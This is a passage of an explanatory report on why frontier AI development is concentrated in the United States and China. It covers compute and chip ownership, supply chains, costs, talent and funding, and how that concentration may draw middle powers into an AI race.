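# Why frontier AI research is concentrated in a few countries, and how this draws other states into an AI race

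## What does it mean for a country to have frontier AI research capacity?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single frontier system can write software, answer research questions and summarise a contract, whereas older AI programs did one job, such as reading postcodes. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier systems, and the two countries also hold most of the hardware. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

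Frontier research capacity is the ability to develop frontier AI at home. A country may have new data centres, or a population that uses chatbots every day, and still depend on foreign companies for every advanced model it runs. Much of the argument about an AI race between states is based on that dependence.

### From chips to a finished model

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets how strongly one small calculating unit in a network acts on another. Training sets these values, rather than programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first gather text, pictures and other data from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of these examples through the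 network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but needs shaping, so in post-training developers give it worked examples of particular tasks and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as with mathematics and code. Finally, they connect it to web search, filters and a chat window, and release it.

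The computing power used for this research is called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at 1.2 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. This many chips need buildings and a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

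Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models, so a government that budgets only for a final run would leave out most of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed a similar pattern in the spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 per cent of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12 per cent of Z.ai's.

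However, much of that spending goes to finding out what works, and a follower can sometimes learn this from the leader at lower cost. It can read papers, study the finished model, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. If followers save a lot this way, they should be spending a larger share of their research compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't really, but as Denain and Wu say, estimates for three companies with wide error bars can't settle the question.

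Frontier research also requires people to choose the experiments, and companies compete hard for them. In late 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and personally brought some of them soup (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

Customers and investors pay for frontier AI research. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on research compute, $2.7 billion on compute to serve users, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of that year and spent $314 million. Both companies spent far more than they earned and needed investors to cover the gap. Income can rise fast, as it did when Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first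 quarter of 2026. Spending can too, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. A state that wants frontier research capacity has to find money on this scale, whether from a company with customers around the world or from its taxpayers, and has to keep finding it because no model leads for long.

### Developing, owning, hosting and using

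People who talk about a country's strength in AI tend to conflate developing frontier models, owning chips, hosting data centres and using AI. Countries do some of these without the others more often than one might expect.

A company can develop frontier AI without owning the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, as Epoch AI points out, and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A count of the chips in a country also includes many that are not used for frontier research. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips are used to select posts and advertisements for social media users, or to run smaller models.

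Malaysia hosts data centres but lacks the other parts of frontier research capacity. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced sizeable data-centre investments there, according to the economic data firm Haver Analytics. 9DASHLINE's essay *Malaysia's gamble* warns that the country may subsidise the computing needs of foreign corporations without a matching gain in local innovation or strategic control. Countries that host data centres also differ in what their chips can do. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats a distinction from earlier research between a "Compute North", whose data centres are good enough for developing AI, a "Compute South", whose data centres mainly run existing models, and a "Compute Desert", which has no significant AI data centres.

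Hosting data centres doesn't give a state exclusive legal control over them either. A state has authority over what happens on its territory, but international law also lets a state make claims on its own nationals abroad, including companies. An American firm that runs a data centre in another country therefore answers to two governments. To find out how common this is, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) identified the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56 per cent. Domestic companies accounted for only 11 per cent of the value across the whole sample.

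The true American share could be higher, because projects accounting for 36 per cent of the total have no identified operator. It could also be lower, because China publishes little about its own facilities and the sample probably misses many of them. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024. Despite this uncertainty, a government with a data centre on its soil should check which country's company operates it.

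Of the four, AI use is the easiest for a country to have without the others. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks economies by the share of working-age people who use AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent, although no Emirati company is among the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's count. The United States, where the largest frontier developers have their headquarters, came 21st with 31.3 per cent. In the next edition, the Emirates extended its lead over second-placed Singapore, as Jassem (2026) reported in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*.

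*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as developing frontier AI if a developer headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or elementary steps of arithmetic. The threshold comes from a California law, Senate Bill 53. France and Canada come close, since Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of July 2026. The test is better at ruling countries out than at ruling them in, because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances. A company that crosses it some years from now may still be far behind the leaders.

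### States outside the frontier

A middle power is a state with real economic or political weight but no frontier AI developer of its own. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a general definition, and writers on AI have usually reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues use it more broadly, to include any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say over how companies deploy the models. Their definition includes Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. All these states must live with models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

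Many states want sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres that they control well enough that no foreign government can switch them off. Definitions in the literature are often broader. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), for example, defines it as the capability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, and divides it into data, compute, models and norms. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. Full control would be very hard to achieve. *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists the requirements, which include data centres, chip fabrication and control over the interfaces through which people use the models. American companies design most advanced chips, so other states that buy them depend on a foreign supplier.

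Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a partial way round this. Once a developer has released such a model, nobody can recall it. Customers can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service or programming interface, so the developer, or a government with power over it, can shut them out. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its two most advanced models, though it later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes much of the world as dependent on Washington's whims for access to frontier AI (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't be cut off from it in this way, but it still can't make the next model and must wait for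 someone else to publish one.

### The idea of a race, and the claim of a feedback loop

An AI race is competition in which states speed up AI development because they expect rivals to do so. Two governments that spend heavily on AI in the hope of economic growth are not racing in this sense. A race does not have to be about weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have borrowed from the nuclear age, describes work on a broader "technology race", which combines the fear and risk of an arms race with features of a patent race, where nobody knows how far off the prize is and the first to reach it gains most. Such a race could include an arms race in military AI.

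In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan that called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). On 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", though AP's *Putin* (2017) also reports that he called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised to share Russian know-how.

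Such talk has grown louder since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a narrative in the United States that a race is already under way, and quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A slogan is weak evidence of what governments do, however. The stronger claim is that the concentration of frontier research itself produces a race and then keeps it going. It has four links:

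1. Few states can do frontier research.
2. Their lead over everyone else grows.
3. Other states feel less safe because of that lead, fearing attack, domination or being cut off, and so they join the race.
4. Their joining makes the leaders speed up, or tighten their control over chips and models.

If the leading states do respond that way, the states outside have more to fear, and the process starts again. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

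Each link can fail on its own, and the following sections test them in turn. Frontier research might stay in two countries while their lead shrinks, because followers copy what the leaders paid to discover. The lead might grow without alarming anyone enough to act, or governments might be alarmed but decide that buying from an ally is safer than building. Middle powers might also spend large sums on national models while Washington and Beijing watch only each other and change nothing in response. In that case, the two leaders could still be in a race that many other states pay to join, but those states' spending would not feed back into the leaders' decisions.

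## How concentrated is frontier AI research today?

The United States has far more computing power than China, and China has far more than any other country, but the two are nearly level in published research. Estimates of concentration therefore depend on what is counted. They also vary between analysts, who have to piece the figures together from customs records, company accounts, satellite photographs and the author lists of scientific papers.

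The compute figures in the table below come from Epoch AI. The other figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). All the countries outside the top two together hold the remaining 18 per cent of compute. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | Notable AI models, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Data centres of every kind, 2025 |
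|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 | 220,520 | 5,427 |
| China | about 10% | 30 | – | 449 |
| South Korea | – | 5 | 5,960 | – |
| United Kingdom | – | 1 | 34,370 | 523 |
| Canada | – | 1 | 31,450 | 337 |
| France | – | 1 | 18,820 | 322 |
| Germany | – | none listed | 48,520 | 529 |
| Japan | – | none listed | 6,280 | 222 |

The last column puts China behind Germany and the United Kingdom because it counts a small server building and a giant AI campus as one data centre each. The other columns may also be misleading.

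### Where the chips go

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them, so customs records show where they go next. Epoch AI uses these records and estimates of China's domestic production to work out each country's share. The American share is rising, and it reached 78 per cent of newly delivered compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report gives China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 per cent by performance. Chinese buyers rely more on slower chips, partly because American export controls limit what companies may sell them.

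An older method was to count the machines themselves. In May 2025, Epoch AI put about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters, which are large groups of chips wired to work together, in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the data, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, but described the split between countries as broadly representative. The Chinese figure is the least reliable, and the Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, treats it as a lower bound because it includes only systems that Epoch AI could verify.

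A sample of machines and a record of trade are quite different ways of measuring, but they give American shares within a few points of each other. Their estimates for China differ more, and China's true share could plausibly be either 10 or 15 per cent.

Smuggling is one reason China's compute is hard to estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap fits a pattern of chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate used allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false reports and missed cases. The other looked at the vendors and brokers who resell such chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then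 resold, so the two estimates should roughly match, and they did overlap a lot. Epoch AI concluded that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

### Why the Emirates sometimes come second

Some rankings of countries by AI computing power include data centres that haven't been built yet, which puts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia just behind the United States and ahead of China.

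The largest Gulf entries in Epoch AI's cluster table are all listed as planned. The biggest is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a stated power capacity of 5 gigawatts and a planned date of 2030. Based on that capacity and date, Epoch AI gives a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million for all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. In Saudi Arabia, a second phase at Neom would add 5.1 million around 2031, and a project by the company Humain would add another 1.5 million by 2030.

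A chart on the data site Voronoi, based on the Epoch AI dataset, lists the ten leading countries as "operating" 496 major clusters equivalent to 79 million H100 chips. That total makes sense only if it includes planned sites, because it is more than four times the world stock at the end of 2025. Even if the stock kept growing at its recent pace of 3.3 times a year, it would reach only about 56 million by the end of 2026. With planned sites included, the Abu Dhabi campus would account for a quarter of the total.

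Counting plans also distorts the comparison between the United States and China. The cluster table includes an American campus for Meta, also at 20 million H100-equivalents, that Epoch AI labels as rumoured and unlikely. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there is so little information about Chinese plans. Counting plans therefore favours countries whose companies tend to announce them. Without the plans, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are again among the countries that share the last 18 per cent.

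Some of these sites will presumably open, and the Emirates might be near the top of a 2030 ranking. But the Emirati company G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, plans to operate it with several American companies, so American firms would use at least some of the chips located there.

### Hosting chips and owning them

The difference between what is located in a country and what its companies own appears throughout the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam.

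The American lead in AI chips is larger when they are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) takes estimated sales of chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and outside research. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share has been falling. All other owners in the world, including other American firms such as xAI, held about 24 per cent.

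The Chinese figure of 5 per cent of the world's stock, about 900,000 H100-equivalents, is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. As a rough correction, adding the median smuggling estimate brings China to about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the customs data, and adding the highest estimate brings it to about 15 per cent. Rented compute would raise China's real access further by an unknown amount, but that amount would have to be enormous to change the ranking.

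Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns AI chips rather than who uses them. OpenAI, for example, rents nearly all its chips, but it used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, two or three times the share that all Chinese companies owned on paper. This distinction matters less when comparing countries, since the owners are mostly American too.

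### The largest sites

National totals don't show how much compute a country has put in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the power for its computers at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

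These numbers for Horinger are analysts' estimates from satellite images and other evidence, not figures from Huawei. The analysts took blurred cooling fans and cars in front of a building as signs that it had started operating. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment, and its compute from company disclosures and the chips Huawei could have had available. If they assumed the wrong chip type or misjudged how full the racks are, the result would change, though probably not by a factor of ten.

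Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. The gap between the United States and China is narrower than the gap between these two sites, because Horinger holds only a small part of China's compute. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the Chinese total, that total was about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Horinger's present capacity equals about 4 per cent of it.

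### Models, and the money behind them

China looks much stronger in a count of models than in a comparison of compute. The United States had 50 notable models in 2025 and China had 30, a ratio of five to three, while the ratio in compute is about seven to one. Stanford HAI took the model counts from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. The criteria for inclusion include advancing the state of the art, being historically important, and being heavily cited, and a model can qualify by meeting any one of them. A country gets credit for a model if at least one author on the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

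"Notable" is a much looser standard than "frontier". The University of Illinois, which is not considered a frontier developer, contributed to three of the models on the 2025 list, as many as Meta or ByteDance. South Korea's third place also appears to have a narrow base, since one company, LG, was behind four notable models that year. The field is concentrated within countries too. OpenAI, Google and China's Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 models, and universities working without a company produced one.

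Adding up the compute used to train each model gives a better idea of who is working at the frontier. The writer Dror Poleg has done this with the same list, dividing the compute for multi-country models equally among the countries involved so that none is counted twice. In data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute. American models have generally used more compute than Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI, but the recent comparison is uncertain because the American developers no longer report their figures.

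Epoch AI has to estimate how much compute developers used to train their models. When possible, it works from the chips a developer used, or from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise, it infers the compute from test scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. This last method would overestimate the compute used by a developer that had found a way to train a good model with less.

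The American financial lead is also large. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on the Stanford survey, describes a significant American edge in capital, and Stanford HAI notes that private AI funding is growing fastest in infrastructure. However, private investment is a poor measure of research spending. It usually means money from outside investors, so it excludes direct state funding and whatever Google or Alibaba pays for out of its own profits. Revenue is also a poor measure, since AI developers can spend far more than they earn.

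Stanford's model counts, the Federal Reserve's cluster charts, Poleg's training compute figures and the Voronoi ranking all use Epoch AI's data. When they agree, they may therefore amount to one piece of evidence rather than four, and an error in Epoch AI's data would appear in all of them.

### Where the researchers are

Researchers are more spread out than chips. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India or Germany. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, at about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. These figures use data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their visible work, such as papers, datasets and models.

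The Zeki data leave out China, so they can't be used to compare it with the United States, which is the most important comparison here. The count is also broad, and the people who could run a frontier training project must be a tiny fraction of the 220,520 it includes. A narrower count by *The Economist*, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), covers only first authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In that count, the United States and China are well ahead.

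Both counts are based on where people work now. Someone who studied in Beijing and moved to California counts as American, so the counts don't show how much the American position depends on other countries' universities. The supply of researchers from abroad may be shrinking. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI.

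Chinese research has gained on American research. In 2021, 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers had an American affiliation and 33 a Chinese one. By 2024, the figures were 46 and 41. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States 12 per cent, but American patents receive 52 per cent of the citations from later patents, and Chinese patents 30 per cent.

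SiliconANGLE reports that AI is "no longer a two-horse race" and mentions South Korea, which files the most AI patents per head. Patents per head are a fair measure of how inventive a country is for its size, but they are little evidence of whether it can build a frontier model, which takes a certain amount of compute however small the population.

### Germany, Japan and France

In May 2025, the United States and China were home to about 90 per cent of AI cluster performance. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in supercomputing, but Epoch AI says they now play "marginal roles" in AI clusters. It attributes the shift largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

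Germany has more AI authors and inventors than any country in the Zeki data except the United States and India, and more data centres than China. But it has no notable model from 2025, while France has one and Japan has none on Stanford's list. Germany's case suggests that having many researchers isn't enough to produce notable models without the compute for them to use.

### Two countries, or one and a distant second?

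The United States leads in compute, revenue and the size of the largest sites, with China a distant second. The ratio is about seven to one in chips delivered and ten to one or more in revenue. Between the American site Colossus 2 and the Chinese site Horinger, it is fourteen to one. No known gap in the data is big enough to reverse the American lead.

The ability to develop advanced models at all is concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. China released 30 notable models in 2025, and no third country released more than five. Chinese models also do better in tests than one would expect from a country with a tenth of the world's compute. The gap between China and third place matters more to most governments than the gap between the United States and China, because nearly all of them are well behind both countries.

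## Why can so few countries do it?

Frontier AI research needs scarce chips, electricity, researchers who have trained large models before, and investors or customers who will provide a lot of money every year. Most rich countries have some of these. American companies have all of them, and Chinese companies have enough of them to hold second place.

### What a leading laboratory costs

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. More than half of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, one of its cloud suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's total costs for the year, including sales and marketing, were more than $34 billion.

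South Korea, a country of 52 million people, spends an unusually large share of its income on research. Its government budgeted about 29.6 trillion won (roughly $21 billion) for all research in 2025, including medicine, space and defence technology. OpenAI spent nearly as much on AI alone. The Dutch government's research budget is about half the size of South Korea's. South Korea raised its budget by about a fifth for 2026, a large increase for a government, but OpenAI's research spending had grown almost two and a half times in a single year.

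Much of this cost is fixed. Serving more users costs more, but developing a model costs the same whether five million people use it or a billion. A small country therefore has to spend as much as a large one to develop a frontier model.

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to the draft share prospectus described in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Epoch AI had estimated $9.7 billion from press reports. A place at the frontier therefore cost over $10 billion in 2025. Working some way behind the frontier is far cheaper. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, amounts that many governments could afford.

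The table below compares OpenAI's research spending in 2025 and its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 with the size of several economies. The $50 billion also pays for serving users, so a state that wanted only the research could spend less.

| Economy | GDP in 2025, approximate | $19 billion as a share of GDP | $50 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $21 trillion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
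| Germany | $5.0 trillion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom | $4.0 trillion | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| France | $3.4 trillion | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Netherlands | $1.3 trillion | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.57 trillion | 3.4% | 8.8% |

For many years NATO asked its members to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. By that standard, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and France could each pay the larger bill alone, though it would strain their budgets. Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands would realistically have to pool money with others. The Emirates could pay alone despite their small economy, because their state investment funds hold well over a trillion dollars. Norway, with a fund of about $2 trillion, could too.

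Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities individually. This stricter view is compatible with the table, which covers only money. Even pooled budgets are still small by comparison. Horizon Europe, the EU's joint research programme for all subjects, has about €95 billion for seven years. That is less than €14 billion a year, which is less than OpenAI spent on research in 2025.

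### How an AI chip is made

The first step is designing the chips. The main vendors in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and all but Huawei are American. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. The four American companies rely on other firms to manufacture their chips.

A manufacturer then needs lithography machines, which use light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML relies on mirrors from the German company Zeiss and on light sources from its own factory in San Diego. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, predicts that the supply of EUV machines will be the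 main limit on the growth of AI compute. It projects that this growth will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031.

Fabrication turns the wafer into working processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Its engineers have learned over many years how to keep defects rare, so a competitor that buys the same machines still gets fewer good chips from each wafer. TSMC has begun production in the United States, but most of its capacity remains in Taiwan.

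The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips placed right beside it. Without this memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. In packaging, the last step, TSMC joins the memory and the processor on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly.

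Japanese companies supply materials and machines for several of these steps. They make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and more than half of its silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the machines that apply the coating for EUV lithography.

A newcomer with money still has to get hold of finished chips. Europe 2031 says that the supply chain is already running close to its maximum, so supplying more chips to one region leaves fewer for the others. The leading developers have also booked capacity years ahead. Dina reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80 per cent of which it couldn't avoid paying. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI chip rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year. The shortage may be easing, however. In early December, The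 Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips.

### Essential suppliers without a frontier developer

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each control a step needed to make the best AI chips at today's scale, but none of them has a frontier AI developer. China has several, although its companies can't buy EUV machines and its chipmakers are well behind TSMC. Even the United States depends on foreign companies for lithography, most fabrication and most high-bandwidth memory.

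A country that carries out an essential step in chip production earns income from it, but that doesn't give it the chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors to order, and Nvidia sells them to whoever pays, mostly American cloud companies. Being near the factory doesn't get a Taiwanese AI developer a discount.

ASML and TSMC also earn less than one might expect, and they need the money for their own work. ASML is one of Europe's most valuable companies, but its 2025 sales were about €33 billion, less than the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. TSMC spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 to stay ahead in chip fabrication. If either company put its income into training models instead, it would risk losing the market position that its income depends on. Their employees' skills don't transfer easily either, since a specialist in ultraviolet optics doesn't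 know how to train a language model.

These countries could try to trade their position for access to chips or models. Europe 2031's optimistic scenario assumes Europe does this to get more American chips. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, lists specialising in one part of the supply chain among four strategies for middle powers. But carrying out a threat to stop deliveries would hurt the supplier, which would lose its biggest customers and still depend on American parts and design software. An essential step in the supply chain therefore gives a government something to bargain with, but not the capacity to do frontier research.

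### Electricity and building permits

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, several times what it had at the end of 2025. At 12 gigawatts, it would be close to the average electricity consumption of the Netherlands.

Countries with enough power may still lack the grid connections or the permission to use it. Ireland's grid operator stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. In 2022, Meta abandoned plans for a very large data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after the Dutch parliament objected, and the government then restricted sites of that size to a few places. Old industrial sites can help, since some in Germany and Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections, according to Europe 2031.

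Electricity limits where data centres go more than it limits which countries can have an AI developer. Researchers in Amsterdam can train a model on chips in Norway, just as OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco use chips in Texas. But a government that wants sovereign AI can't rely on data centres abroad, so it needs enough electricity at home.

### Experienced researchers

A frontier project needs fairly few people. The paper that introduced DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 has about 200 authors, and Germany alone has tens of thousands of people who work on AI. But most countries lack a group of people who have already run very large training projects. These projects fail in ways that small ones don't, and the companies that can afford them rarely publish what went wrong.

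Talent tends to follow compute, because researchers learn by running experiments and go where they can run the most. The pay is better there too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

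Researchers do move the other way, and Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral. A country that can offer a few dozen such people enough chips and good pay could probably build a team within a few years. It would then need to keep adding chips, or the researchers would leave.

### Investors, customers and cloud companies

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. The company raised more than $100 billion in its stock market listing in November. By comparison, Mistral's September 2025 funding round, very large by European standards, raised €1.7 billion. ASML provided €1.3 billion of that, so some of the profit from the chip supply chain has reached a European developer.

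Even American investors limit how much they will put into frontier AI. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) describes OpenAI giving investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round and finding it expensive to borrow. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its future compute bill would be about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). A developer in a country with a small stock market would run out of lenders long before reaching that amount.

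A developer that gains customers fast enough can eventually cover its costs from revenue. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first quarterly operating profit of that period. Software is easy to sell abroad, so the size of the home market may matter less to an AI developer than to a carmaker. But the developer still needs someone to fund its losses until it becomes profitable.

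In the United States, cloud companies provided much of the money and computing power for frontier AI research. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic and rent it chips, and Microsoft did the same for OpenAI. They could afford to build data centres early because they already earned large profits from advertising, shopping and software. Alibaba plays a similar part in China, where it develops models and runs a cloud business. Europe has no equivalent. OVHcloud, one of its largest cloud companies, has yearly revenue of about €1.1 billion, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research alone in 2025.

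### France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates

The Paris company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released its weights later that month. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training before the weights were released improved the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Mistral describes it as the best open-weight model for coding.

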